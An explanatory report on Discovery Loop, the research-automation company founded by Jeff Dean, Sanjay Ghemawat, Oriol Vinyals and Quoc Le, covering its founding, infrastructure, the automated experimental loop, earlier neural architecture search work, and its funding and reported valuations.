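# Discovery Loop: the company founded by Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le to automate research

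## How Discovery Loop was founded

Discovery Loop is a company that builds AI systems to carry out scientific and engineering research. Four senior Google researchers, Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, announced it on August 5, 2026. Dean is its chief executive. The founders want to automate what they call the experimental loop, in which someone proposes an experiment, runs it, evaluates the result and uses it to choose the next experiment. They have started with machine learning and plan to expand to fields such as medicine and energy.

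Agents, AI models that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a code editor, do much of the work. Running them at scale takes a lot of compute, the processing power, mostly on specialised chips, needed to train and run AI models. Google agreed to supply it for at least the first year and bought a stake. Discovery Loop is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit that its directors must weigh alongside shareholders' interests. On December 2, 2026, Dean announced that the company had closed its seed round, the first substantial sale of shares to outside investors, at $1.2 billion. It had 43 people by then.

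### The four founders

On Discovery Loop's website, the founders list their achievements, from early Google Search to the Gemini models, without crediting them to individuals. Their careers overlap a good deal, but other accounts show roughly who built what.

Dean, who is 58, joined Google in 1999, three years after earning a doctorate in computer science at the University of Washington. He said in a speech reported by GeekWire that the company had 20 people at the time, but in a post on X he gave the figure as 25. Search Engine Roundtable (2026), which reproduced the post, calls him employee number 30. According to *Jeff Dean*, his speaker biography for AI Infra Summit, he co-designed many generations of Google's systems for crawling and indexing the web and answering search queries, as well as much of the underlying software that spreads a single job over many machines.

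Ghemawat, a Google Senior Fellow, was Dean's partner in that work for more than two decades. Radical Ventures, one of the two firms that led the seed round, credits Ghemawat with the architecture of the Google File System and Bigtable. The file system splits very large files into pieces and stores copies of each piece on several machines, so the data survives when one breaks. Bigtable, which Dean co-designed, stores structured records in tables too big for one computer.

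Dean and Ghemawat also wrote the 2004 paper that introduced MapReduce. A programmer using MapReduce writes two short functions, "map", which turns each piece of input into pairs of a key and a value, and "reduce", which combines all the values that share a key. To count how often each word appears in a huge collection of documents, map produces a pair for each occurrence of a word, with the word as the key and 1 as the value, and reduce adds up the 1s for each word. The system handles everything else, including dividing the work among many machines, moving data between them and rerunning whatever fails. A company that hopes to run thousands of experiments in parallel faces much the same engineering problem.

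Dean moved into machine learning with Google Brain, a research team that began in 2011. BNN Bloomberg's *Ex-Google chief scientist Jeff Dean’s AI startup Discovery Loop raises US$1.2 billion* (2026), a Reuters story, calls Dean a co-founder of the team, and Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* calls Le one. Dean and Le were both in the founding group, along with Greg Corrado and Andrew Ng, Le's doctoral adviser.

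Radical Ventures names Le as a co-inventor of sequence-to-sequence learning. A sequence-to-sequence model turns one string of items into another that may differ in length, as translation requires. Le then spent years working to automate the design of AI models. This included neural architecture search, in which a program proposes neural network designs, tests them and uses the scores to pick new ones. Of the four founders' earlier work, Le's work on automated design is the closest to their current goal of automating research.

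Vinyals worked on sequence-to-sequence models too. He joined Google in 2013 after a short email exchange with Dean, according to the farewell note quoted in The Next Web's *Google named the new boss of Gemini 4*. At DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, he co-led AlphaStar, a program that learned to play the strategy game StarCraft II at the level of top human players. He and Dean later became co-leads of Gemini, Google's main family of AI models.

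The founders' joint list of projects that they "pioneered" or "led the creation of" wrongly includes AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional structure of proteins. Vinyals was one of the AlphaFold paper's many authors, but John Jumper and DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis led the project and won a share of a 2024 Nobel Prize for it.

Reports also differ on Dean's last title at Google. In April 2023 Google merged Brain and DeepMind into Google DeepMind and put Hassabis in charge. Fortune (2023) reported that Dean, until then the head of Google's AI research, moved out of management and became Google's chief scientist. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) calls him chief scientist of Google DeepMind. His role was broader, since he worked with both Google DeepMind and Google Research, a separate division.

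### From the idea to the announcement

In June 2026 Dean gave the commencement speech at the University of Washington's computer science school and recalled how he "got the itch to join a startup in 1999". GeekWire looked back at the speech in August and found no hint of a new company. Dean did include tools that speed up scientific discovery and engineering in a list of problems he told the graduates to consider working on.

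That same month, Google DeepMind lost Jumper and Noam Shazeer, two of its best-known researchers, within 48 hours (Fortune, 2026). Shazeer was another co-lead of Gemini. No source ties their exits to Discovery Loop, but they are why so many people saw the August departures as part of a pattern.

Dean told Steven Levy of Wired, who interviewed all four founders, that the idea came in the last few weeks before the launch. GeekWire and The Next Web repeat this account, and it fits what is known about the fundraising. Jordan Jacobs, a partner at Radical Ventures, wrote in the week of the announcement that the team had shown the firm its slides "just a few weeks back", which would put the pitch in July.

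On July 25, eleven days before the launch, Dean spoke to 6,000 aspiring founders at Startup School, an event run by the start-up investor Y Combinator. When the interviewer asked which areas new companies should tackle, Dean described the concept of Discovery Loop without mentioning that he was already working on it, according to *Four Top Google Scientists Are Leaving to Start Their Own AI Company* (Small, 2026), which draws on Wired. Small concludes that Dean hardly hid the plan to leave. The June speech makes that less certain, because Dean was recommending the same field to students when, by his own account, the company probably did not exist yet. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, knew before the public did. According to Small, Pichai tried to persuade the group to stay and eventually gave them his blessing.

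The news came out on Wednesday, August 5, in two memos to Google's staff. Pichai and Hassabis announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would stop running Google DeepMind day to day and become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief technology officer, took over as senior vice president responsible for Gemini. Near the end of his memo, Pichai added that Dean and Ghemawat were leaving to start an independent public benefit corporation, with Google as a founding investor. He did not name the company or mention Le or Vinyals.

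Dean announced the company's name on X later that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves* (2026). The company's website, live the same day, listed four founders, including two whom Pichai had not mentioned, as The Next Web pointed out. The Next Web reported in its headline that both of Gemini's co-leads quit on one day, which doesn't count Shazeer, who had left in June.

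Accounts of the timing differ slightly. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, reports that Pichai and Hassabis told employees about the leadership change at the end of the London working day, and that the news about Dean broke minutes later. In the text that Google published, Pichai covers both in a single message. A Google spokesperson told Axios that the two moves were unconnected. No account of that week offers evidence against this, though covering both in one message probably made them look connected.

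### Four people and a pitch deck

Dean announced the company in a thread on X, and Jacobs reprinted excerpts with some of the slides. Dean wrote that the four had worked together for between 14 and 30 years, which means some of them were working together before Google existed. They had made a pitch deck, shown it to a few venture capital firms and picked Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures to lead the funding. Lightspeed, Kleiner Perkins, Doerr Capital and Alphabet were to join.

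The company had no employees besides its founders, and Dean said the first tasks were finding an office and hiring. The investors had committed, but the seed round was still open, and Dean expected to close it "over the next few weeks". The founders had not yet started work on the company's infrastructure and models.

Some early descriptions made Discovery Loop sound slightly more established than it was. GeekWire reported that the company was based in Palo Alto with a lean team of its own. Radical Ventures wrote that it was building an in-person team there, which was closer to the truth because the founders had no office yet.

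Dean's last day at Google was Thursday, August 6, according to his post the day before. (The AI Corner says he left on August 5, the day of the announcement.) On the morning of August 7, he appeared on stage at Stanford University, about twelve and a half hours after leaving Google, according to Liu (2026) in *“只失业了一秒钟”，Jeff Dean离开谷歌后首谈创业*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The title quotes Dean's joke that he had been unemployed for only one second. Dean said that leaving made him a little nervous and that he had confidence in the colleagues who stayed.

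Dean probably gave this talk, his first in public after Google, on August 7, the date given by counting Liu's twelve and a half hours from August 6. Fore (2026), in *Ex-Google chief scientist tells Gen Z the trick is not to master*, published on August 19, says that Dean spoke "yesterday" at a symposium of the Asian American Scholar Forum, a group that promotes Asian American scientists and scholars. But the Forum's *Save the Date* (2026) lists the symposium for August 7 to 9 at Stanford's Memorial Auditorium. Liu's article of August 9 had also already reported the same advice as Fore's, to skim ten papers, or even a hundred abstracts, rather than read one paper closely.

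### Hiring and the first four months

The main source for the following months is the company itself. In *Our Seed Round*, posted on December 2, Dean (2026) writes that thousands of people applied for jobs within 24 hours of the launch. The founders held more than 400 interviews in person before they had an office, mostly over coffee at a favourite cafe. By December, what Dean calls the "founding team" had grown to 43 people.

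That number probably includes the four founders, since Dean writes that three members of the team hold the ACM Prize in Computing, an Association for Computing Machinery award for early or mid-career work, and he and Ghemawat shared that prize for 2012. If so, the company hired 39 people in just under four months and held at least ten interviews for each of them. Several others on the team won medals at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school pupils, and many had founded companies or led important projects. Dean describes the group as a mix of people with decades of experience and people early in their careers. He wanted colleagues who would collaborate rather than compete and who could work on many kinds of problems.

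Very little of this hiring was visible from outside at the time. FutureSearch's *How many employees beyond its four founders will Discovery Loop have*, a machine-written forecast, found only 12 or 13 identifiable employees about fourteen weeks after the launch, around mid-November. They came from Google, DeepMind, OpenAI and Clarifai, an image-recognition company. The four named were Russ Cox, who led development of the Go programming language at Google for years; Matthew Zeiler, the founder of Clarifai; Kathleen Kenealy; and Phitchaya Mangpo Phothilimthana.

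On that basis, FutureSearch gave a median forecast of 36 employees beyond the founders by August 2027. Discovery Loop seems to have passed that number eight months early. This is probably because the forecast relied on public profiles, which people are often slow to update, though a burst of hiring in late November is also possible. FutureSearch itself listed undercounting as a risk.

The figure of 43 is also uncertain because Dean does not say whether the team includes people who have signed but not yet started. Some researchers who leave DeepMind in Britain must wait six to twelve months before working for a competitor, and FutureSearch mentions that such terms might affect S. M. Ali Eslami, a recruit from DeepMind in Britain. Stanciuc (2026), in *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research*, simply reports 43 staff.

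Dean writes that within several days of the launch the company had its own version control system, which tracks changes to code, and its own distributed file system. It also had a scheduler, which decides when and on which machines each experiment runs, and a "coding harness", the software that lets an AI model write and run code. Google's engineers needed years to develop distributed file systems and schedulers of this kind for large clusters of machines. If Dean's account is right, Discovery Loop had working versions within days, with hardly any staff. He does not say how much of the code AI agents wrote.

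By December 2 the company had run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops, in which agents try to improve its models and infrastructure. It had also begun sharing early results with a few other companies. Dean doesn't name the companies or the results, so for now the number of loops is only a measure of activity.

In August, Dean had expected the seed round to be settled in "the next few weeks", but it was announced seventeen weeks later. All six investors from the original announcement remained in the round, joined by more than 200 individuals, many of them scientists. Dean described the round as oversubscribed, meaning that investors had offered more money than the company set out to raise.

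## The founders' case: automating the cycle of experiments

The founders argue that research is slow because so much of it is repetitive manual work. On its website, Discovery Loop describes the experimental loop as labour-intensive in many fields and hard to scale by hand. The founders want AI systems to carry out every step and run thousands of experiments at once. They hope a handful of people could then do faster and better research than very large teams do today.

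Much of the delay the founders have in mind is time spent waiting for researchers to look at results. In autumn 2026 Dean discussed the company on stage with Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist and one of its investors. DeepTech's *Jeff Dean对话李飞飞* (2026), a Chinese report of the conversation, gives Dean's example of an experiment that ends at two in the morning, with a result the researchers may not look at until eight. An automated system could analyse the result at once, decide what to try next and start the new run. On a large project it could also combine several teams' results, which would save some of the time people spend coordinating.

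Liu reported in August that Dean also expects future models to have something close to doctoral-level knowledge of many fields at once, which no human researcher can match. Such a model might notice connections that specialists miss. This part of the argument is more speculative than the part about saving time, because it depends on models having good scientific ideas, whereas an agent can save six hours just by reading results at two in the morning.

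In his first talk after leaving Google, Dean imagined cutting an iteration from a week to an hour while running thousands of experiments in parallel, according to DeepTech's *Jeff Dean单飞后首次公开亮相* (2026). A model would identify the most promising directions and give them more compute. By the autumn he had a long-term goal of making experts 20 to 50 times as productive. In December he wrote that productivity per person at the company was already at least ten times what its team had seen elsewhere, "based on various metrics". He didn't name the metrics, so the figure is hard to interpret.

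### One experiment, step by step

Dean illustrated the loop to Li with the example of a model that interprets MRI scans. An automated system tries different neural network designs and keeps the ones that are more accurate. The details below are hypothetical, but they show one turn of such a loop and where the four systems the company built are used.

The agent begins with the records of earlier experiments. If they show that the current model often misses very small abnormalities, the agent might propose a network that keeps more fine detail in its early layers. A person could also propose this. The company expects ideas to come at first from people and AI together, because Le thinks today's models are weak at finding novel ones.

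Next, the agent has to turn the proposal into code. The coding harness lets it open files, edit them, run tests and read the error messages, so it can fix its mistakes before it uses any expensive compute. Dean describes the company's harness as "organized around collaboration", and researchers use it to work alongside agents.

The version control system stores the edited code. A small human team can manage with an ordinary system and some discipline, but a thousand agents editing the same program would soon interfere with each other's changes. Each agent needs its own version of the code, and each score needs a link to the exact version that produced it. Otherwise the company could be unable to reproduce an excellent result. A good record also lets an agent return to any earlier version, or combine two changes that each helped separately.

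The experiment then joins a queue. The cluster scheduler finds, say, eight free chips, starts the job on them and restarts it elsewhere if a machine breaks. It also has to divide chips among competing experiments. A promising line of work may warrant more chips, and stopping a run that is clearly failing after an hour frees eight chips for something else.

During training, the network processes scans in batches. After each batch, the training program slightly adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce its errors. The distributed file system supplies the same scans to every machine that needs them. It also stores checkpoints, saved copies of the partly trained network, so a crash in the fifth hour doesn't erase the first four hours of training.

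When training ends, an evaluator, which can be any test or measurement, scores the result. Here the score could be the share of correct answers on scans not used in training. Training starts from random numbers, so the same code gives a slightly different score each time. If the new design gets 91.4% right and the old one 91.0%, the agent may need to repeat both runs before relying on the 0.4-point difference.

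Finally, the agent decides whether to keep the change, adds the outcome to the records and makes its next proposal. Without these records, agents would keep trying things that had already failed. According to DeepTech's report of the autumn talk, the company was studying how its systems could build up experience from earlier experiments. It had about 20 automated improvement loops running at the time. The 5,000 loops that Dean reported in December are probably the total run up to then.

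A company could assemble most of this from existing products. Dean favors building all four systems because they give the company "complete control" over how people and agents write experiments and code changes, and over when and where the experiments run. The agents can also work on the systems themselves. If the scheduler leaves chips idle, for example, an agent can rewrite part of it and check whether idle time falls.

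Dean and Ghemawat had already tried a small version of this at Google. *Google首席科学家Jeff Dean*, by 张 (Zhang), reports on a July interview with Y Combinator in which Dean described how they used an agent to speed up low-level software libraries. They wrote a "skill", a set of instructions that taught the agent to measure the code's speed, improve it, measure again and repeat. Dean called the process quite efficient. It was also an easy case, since timing code requires few resources and there is little doubt about what "faster" means.

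### What a thousand parallel runs can buy

Suppose Discovery Loop ran 1,000 experiments in parallel and each took six hours. It could complete four rounds a day, or 20,000 runs in five days. If a person needed half an hour to set up each run and read its result, that would take 10,000 hours, or about five years for one full-time researcher.

But those five days still allow only 20 successive rounds, because an experiment that builds on another's result can't start until the other one ends. A researcher who starts one run each morning and reads the result the next day gets through five rounds. In this example, automation therefore makes the longest possible chain of discoveries four times as long, while the number of experiments in each round can grow a thousandfold.

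The value of the extra breadth depends on the problem. If researchers have 1,000 plausible, independent ideas, testing them all in six hours would be an enormous gain. But if the next step depends on understanding why the last one failed, most of the 1,000 runs will be guesses, and many will be near-duplicates.

Testing many changes at once also makes lucky results more common. Suppose that repeated runs of the same code vary with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, and that none of the 1,000 changes helps. If the variation follows a normal distribution, the best of the 1,000 scores will tend to be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, which will look like an improvement of about 0.65 points. The company can deal with this by running the best 20 candidates 50 times each and averaging their scores. This cuts the random variation by a factor of about seven, but it takes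 1,000 runs, which is one of the 20 rounds.

If each run needs eight chips, the total is 20,000 × 6 × 8 = 960,000 chip-hours, equivalent to 8,000 chips running continuously for five days. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the company would spend $1.92 million in those five days, or about $140 million over a year at the same rate. This excludes the compute that the agents use to read, think and write code. The pay of a few supervising researchers would be tiny in comparison, so compute would replace labour as the main cost. These numbers help explain why a company of 43 people would raise $1.2 billion.

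Shorter experiments also help, by allowing more rounds in the same time. If each run took one hour, the same 8,000 chips could complete 120 rounds in five days. They would still use 960,000 chip-hours, but the chain of discoveries could be six times as long. This gives the company a strong reason to keep its experiments small whenever it can.

AI laboratories already work like this to some extent. Dean told Li that researchers usually try many ideas at small scale and put the successful ones into the next large model, and that Google developed Gemini this way. But a change that helps a small model may not help a large one, so at some point the company has to pay for big, slow runs to check.

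The length of the experiment also limits Dean's scenario of cutting an iteration from a week to an hour. Suppose six days of a seven-day iteration consist of people writing code, waiting for each other and reading results, and the experiment takes one day. Automating all the human work would make the iteration seven times as fast. Getting it down to an hour would also require the experiment to run 24 times as fast. Dean seems to accept this. He told Li that computers still need time to train models, store data and analyse results, and that he doesn't find limitless acceleration credible.

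### Why they start with machine learning

Discovery Loop is starting with machine learning research and engineering, along with hardware design. Dean's main reason is that experiments in these fields can run on computers. An agent can write the code, run it and get a score, whereas much of biology and materials science requires someone to handle samples or repair instruments. In Liu's account of the August talk, chip design belonged to a later stage, together with biology, drug discovery and materials, but by the autumn Dean was including hardware design in the first group.

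Machine learning also offers many loops to automate. DeepTech's August article describes possible loops for the choice of training data, the design of evaluations and the training algorithm, which the company could then connect. For training data, an agent might change the proportions of code, textbooks and web pages, train a small model on each mixture and compare the scores. Designing evaluations looks harder to automate because the system would need a way to score the test itself, such as checking how well its results predict a model's performance on real work.

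The founders also plan to be their own first customers. In the launch thread that Jacobs reprinted, Dean said the rapid feedback from doing so "is the way to build something amazing". When an agent damages the company's own training code, its builders find out quickly and know enough to diagnose the fault. An outside customer might take weeks to report the same fault, and might not want to share the data involved.

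Some improvements would also speed up the search for later ones. If an agent makes the training program 10% faster, the company can run about 10% more experiments on the same chips. Five such improvements in a row would make the program about 61% faster, since 1.1 to the fifth power is about 1.61. This compounding is one reason people connect the company with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors with little or no human help.

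The drawback is that the first customers, Dean and his colleagues, are unusually expert. They know what a good machine learning experiment looks like and can spot a suspicious result, so a tool that works well for them may still be hard for a chemist or a civil engineer to use.

### Which problems fit the method

According to its website, the company's approach will be able to solve "any learning loop with measurable outcomes" in science and engineering. In practice, a problem fits this description if someone can try one thing after another and an evaluator can score each attempt. Making a program faster or a medical model more accurate fits easily. Designing a chip fits if a simulator can estimate how much power the chip will use. Developing a battery material also fits, although somebody has to make and test each candidate.

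Software translation is an especially good fit. Dean said in the July interview that agents had become efficient at rewriting software in another programming language because the original code is a very clear specification. The agent can give both versions the same input, and if the outputs differ, something is wrong.

Theory is a harder case. Li pointed out that Newton and Einstein made great advances through mathematics and thought, without running large numbers of experiments, and asked whether the company's approach would tilt science towards experiment. Dean replied that there is no strict boundary between the two. An automated system could propose a theory to explain existing data, then keep revising it to be simpler and explain more. That would also be a learning loop, if the system had a usable measure of simplicity and explanatory power. For an equation, it could count the terms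 and check the predictions. It is much less clear how to score a new concept that changes which questions scientists ask.

Dean gave a related example from mathematics. AI systems have solved hard problems, but some of their proofs run to hundreds of pages in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The computer can confirm that such a proof is correct even if people find no simple or elegant idea in it. Human mathematicians working on a proof often develop methods that help with other problems, so a measurable outcome can leave out part of what researchers want. Dean still sees value in the machine's proof, because knowing that a problem has a solution may encourage people to look for a simpler one.

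For its long-term targets, the company points to the Grand Challenges for Engineering, a list of 14 problems that the US National Academy of Engineering published in 2008. The company's website names six of them, which concern new medicines, health informatics, affordable solar power, clean water, computer security and better tools for scientists.

On the website, the founders describe systems "capable of taking on" these challenges. In his launch thread, Dean makes the more modest and more defensible claim that the approach can help with important subproblems in nearly all 14. For clean water, an automated loop could search for a membrane that removes salt with less energy, because salt and energy use are both measurable. But whether a town then gets a treatment plant depends on money, politics and construction, which nobody can test in 1,000 parallel experiments.

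### Earlier attempts to automate machine learning research

Dean traces the idea for the company to neural architecture search, which Le helped develop. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Barret Zoph and Le used one neural network, the controller, to design others. The controller wrote out each design as a series of choices, such as the number and size of the filters in each layer and which layers to connect. (A filter is a small pattern detector that the network applies across an image.) The system then built the network, trained it and tested it on images it had not seen in training. The resulting accuracy determined the controller's reward.

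The controller learned by trial and error. Its own parameters, written θ, set the probability P of each design a. The aim was to choose θ so that the average reward R would be as high as possible. After a batch of m designs, the system adjusted θ in the direction

(1/m) Σ ∇ log P(a; θ) × (R − b),

where b is a running average of earlier rewards and the sum covers all the designs in the batch. The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which a small change to θ raises log P fastest. If a design did better than b, the adjustment made similar choices more likely, and if it did worse, less likely.

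Zoph and Le tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small images in ten categories. Their system trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time on 800 chips. The best design had an error rate of 3.65%, 0.09 percentage points lower than the best comparable human design, and ran slightly faster. A second search produced a component for language models that beat the previous record at predicting words in a standard collection of text.

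In a follow-up paper, Zoph, Le and two colleagues reported that the image search used 800 chips for 28 days, or about 540,000 chip-hours. That is more than half the total in the parallel-runs example. The search trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time, which makes about 16 successive batches. So ten years ago the method already relied on many parallel experiments, few successive rounds and a great deal of computing. The search gave Google a small improvement on a small benchmark.

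Later searches produced more useful designs. Dean mentioned the Evolved Transformer, which David So, Chen Liang and Le published in 2019. They started from the Transformer, the network design behind almost all large language models, and searched for better variants. One variant matched the translation quality of a large standard Transformer while using about 38% fewer parameters.

All of these searches relied on building blocks that people had designed. In *AutoML-Zero* (2020), Real, Liang, Le and a colleague tried to do without them. They represented a learning algorithm as a short program with three parts, one to set up its memory, one to make predictions and one to learn from each example. The instructions were basic mathematical operations, such as adding two numbers or multiplying a matrix by a vector. The search began with empty programs and had no built-in concept of a neural network.

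Real and colleagues used an evolutionary method. At each step, the system took a random sample from a population of programs, copied the best one and made a random change to the copy, such as adding or deleting an instruction. The new program replaced the oldest in the population. They estimated that even for a trivial task, as few as one in a trillion programs might work, so they used tiny test problems, which let a single processor core check thousands of programs per second.

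The search reinvented simple neural networks, including backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how each parameter contributed to an error. On simplified image tasks, the best evolved program reached about 84% accuracy, compared with 82% for a simple hand-designed neural network. The evolved program used several techniques that researchers had already found, including averaging a model's parameters over the course of training.

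This was an impressive demonstration, but the search mostly rediscovered things that people already knew. Google Research's blog post *AutoML-Zero* calls the work preliminary and says the search had not yet evolved any fundamentally new algorithms. The search also needed a lot of compute.

Language models have since changed how a system can search. Dean told Li that researchers used to write complicated programs to specify which designs a search could try. Now they can describe the goal in ordinary language, and an agent can design the model, run the experiment and revise its plan. AutoML-Zero changed programs at random and relied on testing huge numbers of them. An agent tests far fewer, but it can draw on published research to guess which changes might help. Dean also said in July that agents could work on some problems for days or weeks, and that they had progressed faster on complex tasks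 than he expected.

The history also gives some reason for caution, because automated search has not led to radically different networks. In 2017 Dean, Le and others introduced a large-scale version of "mixture of experts", in which a model uses only some of its parts for each input. Dean expected network designs to then become much more varied, perhaps closer to biological brains. But he told Li that most of today's versions still have a fairly regular structure. The older search methods may have been too weak to find something better, or regular designs may be hard to beat on today's chips. If the second explanation is right, better agents will find only modest gains in network design.

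### Why they left Google

At Stanford in August, the host asked Dean what he could do outside Google that he couldn't do inside it. In Liu's account, Dean's first answer was focus, because everyone at a small company can work towards the same goal without the other business and distractions of a large organisation. *Jeff Dean离开Google后首亮相* (2026), on the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅), adds that a small team avoids much of the work of coordination. It also summarises the opposing argument that large companies are better placed to build infrastructure and pay for long-term research.

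Dean's second answer was that compute is now available to rent. Only companies as large as Google used to have enough machines for large-scale machine learning research, but a well-funded small team can now get them from a cloud provider. This removes what was probably the best reason for researchers like these to stay at Google. The team still has to find the money, though, and most start-ups can't afford a bill like the one in the parallel-runs example.

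Ghemawat's reason was more technical. According to 鲍 (Bao), in *谷歌“第30号员工”Jeff Dean携三位科学家集体出走，Gurley开出药方*, he said Google's existing infrastructure suits consumer apps and advertising, while research infrastructure has very different requirements. A search engine has to answer every user within a fraction of a second, so its engineers value reliability and change it carefully. A research system runs huge batches of jobs whose results nobody needs immediately. Many will fail, and each may use slightly different code.

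Discovery Loop gets its compute from Google, but Ghemawat's point applies mainly to the software that manages the machines. The company can rent Google's chips and still run its own file system and scheduler on them.

Google could presumably have built separate infrastructure for the four founders, so focus may have mattered more. Bao also reports that Google had been moving AI researchers to Gemini and giving other projects lower priority. A plan to automate research in general would have had to compete with Gemini for people and chips, even with the support of both of Gemini's remaining co-leads.

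## The investors' case and the reported valuations

Outside Google, the four founders needed investors to pay for their research. When Dean announced the $1.2 billion seed round, he did not say how much investors valued the company at. The often-cited figures of $10 billion and $50 billion come from press reports about negotiations.

### The confirmed round and the reported prices

When the company launched, *Radical Ventures backs Google superstars' new AI science startup* (Hemmadi, 2026) reported that Radical and Khosla had co-led a round of undisclosed size. Later in August, according to Stanciuc, Business Insider reported that the company was in talks to raise about $1 billion at a valuation of around $10 billion.

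In September, the Chinese business news outlet 界面 (Jiemian) reported a much higher target valuation. According to its *AI初创公司Discovery Loop据报寻求融资，估值目标500亿美元* (2026), Discovery Loop was seeking a new round at about $50 billion. The item did not include the round's size, lead investor or timetable. According to the item, the terms could change and the company might not get that valuation.

No outlet seems to have confirmed, revised or denied the $50 billion since then. FutureSearch (2026) found no confirmed valuation by mid-November. On December 2, the Reuters story on BNN Bloomberg didn't mention a valuation, and Stanciuc repeated only the $10 billion. The $50 billion is an almost three-month-old asking price that nobody has publicly agreed to pay.

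Radical Ventures, based in Toronto, and Khosla Ventures, based in the San Francisco Bay Area, led the round. Some of the other funds have long-standing ties to the founders. Kleiner Perkins invested in Google in 1999, the year Dean arrived there. John Doerr led that investment, and his own firm, Doerr Capital, is in the new round.

Dean named seven of the more than 200 individual investors. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun are Turing Award winners known for their work on neural networks, and Jennifer Doudna won a Nobel Prize for the gene-editing method CRISPR. The others are Fei-Fei Li; John Hennessy, a former president of Stanford; Raquel Urtasun, who founded the self-driving company Waabi; and Vint Cerf, who co-designed the internet's basic protocols.

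These people can judge the founders' abilities better than most investors, but many of them have ties to Google or the founders. Hinton, Li and Cerf have all worked at Google, and Hennessy became chair of Alphabet's board in 2018. Vinyals has joined a venture fund that LeCun started. Dean didn't say how much any of them invested. If 200 people invested $100,000 each, the total would be $20 million, less than 2% of the round.

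### Pre-money and post-money

A valuation can leave out the new investment or include it. The pre-money valuation is the value of the company just before the investment, and the post-money valuation is the value just after it:

post-money valuation = pre-money valuation + investment

The new investors' share is the investment divided by the post-money valuation.

Suppose Discovery Loop has 1 billion shares and raises $1 billion at a pre-money valuation of $10 billion. Each share costs $10, so the investors get 100 million new shares, or 9.1% of the new total of 1.1 billion. If the $10 billion is instead the post-money valuation, the existing shares are worth $9 billion, or $9 each. The same investment then buys about 111 million new shares, or 10% of the new total.

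The outlets that repeat Business Insider's figure don't specify which kind of valuation it is. For Discovery Loop, the possible shares are:

| Investment and valuation | New investors' share if pre-money | New investors' share if post-money |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion at $10 billion | 9.1% | 10% |
| $1.2 billion at $10 billion | 10.7% | 12% |
| $1.2 billion at $50 billion | 2.3% | 2.4% |

The seed investors' share of the company depends mainly on the size of the valuation. They own about a ninth if it was $10 billion and about a fortieth if it was $50 billion. The type of valuation changes their share by about one percentage point at most.

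A valuation can also overstate what a company is worth. FutureSearch mentions that some financial databases list the seed round as convertible preferred stock, which start-up investors usually buy. If another company buys the start-up, holders of these shares can typically either take back their original investment before ordinary shareholders get anything, or convert to ordinary shares and take their percentage of the price.

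Discovery Loop hasn't published its terms, but suppose its seed investors have this right and own 10.7%. If a buyer paid $5 billion for the company, converting would bring them about $536 million, so they would take back their $1.2 billion instead. They would gain from converting only if the price were above $11.2 billion. This protection makes a preferred share worth more than one of the founders' ordinary shares. But the usual valuation multiplies the price of a preferred share by the total number of shares, as if they were all equally valuable.

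### Why there may have been two rounds

The reported $10 billion valuation is probably for Discovery Loop's seed round, and the $50 billion valuation for a later round that the company was exploring. The difference need not reflect a fivefold rise in the company's value in a month.

The timing supports this. Jacobs and Dean's *Jeff Dean on Launching Discovery Loop* named the lead investors at the launch, and lead investors normally settle the price, at least roughly, before they commit. The $1 billion in Business Insider's report is also close to the $1.2 billion the company eventually raised. 界面 also treats the two prices separately, describing $50 billion as the target for a new round and $10 billion as the previous month's price.

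The size of the investors' stakes also suggests the lower valuation. If Radical and Khosla each invested $400 million at $50 billion post-money, each would own 0.8% of the company. At $10 billion pre-money, each would own about 3.6%, a more plausible stake for leading the first round.

But the price could still have risen within a single round. The seed round stayed open for months and was oversubscribed, so later investors could have paid more than the first ones. If so, neither reported figure would describe the whole round.

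A later round at $50 billion would give the seed investors a large gain on paper. Suppose they own 10.7% of the company and it then raises another $5 billion at $50 billion post-money. The new investors would get 10%, which would reduce the seed investors' share to about 9.6%. That share would be worth $4.8 billion, four times what the seed investors paid, but they couldn't easily turn it into cash unless someone bought their shares or the company.

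### The backers' reasons

In its announcement, Radical Ventures calls the scientific method perhaps the most powerful algorithm people have invented. Like the founders, it objects that people still carry out the method by hand. Radical was founded on the idea that AI would replace traditional software and speed up science and engineering, so a company that automates experiments fits its strategy closely.

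Much of Radical's case is about the founders' record. Radical says they include three of the most-cited AI researchers and two of the most-cited researchers in distributed systems, which spread computing work over many machines. Dean is presumably counted in both groups, since there are only four founders. Radical calls him "widely considered the greatest software engineer of all time". It also repeats the founders' overstated claim about AlphaFold.

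Radical's most specific argument is that automated science will need leading AI models running on the largest computer systems, and that the founders have worked on chips, models and products with billions of users. This is more persuasive than a general appeal to talent, because many good researchers can design an experiment but few have built the software that keeps thousands of machines busy when some are always failing. Dean's account of how quickly the company built its own infrastructure is some evidence that the founders' experience carries over to the new company.

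Radical expects AI-driven progress in science to "mark an extraordinary moment in human history", but it doesn't estimate the market size, revenue or timing. Its argument seems to be that success in medicine, materials and energy would be so valuable that a precise estimate isn't needed yet.

Samir Kaul, a partner at Khosla Ventures, gave a fuller account on the August 7 episode of the technology talk show TBPN, *AI Viruses, OpenAI's First Device, WSJ Mansion Section* (2026). He said his firm had passed on virtually all of the AI laboratories founded since OpenAI and Anthropic. He considered their founders superstars but thought talent alone couldn't justify the money and valuations involved. He couldn't see how most of these companies would do anything the biggest laboratories wouldn't.

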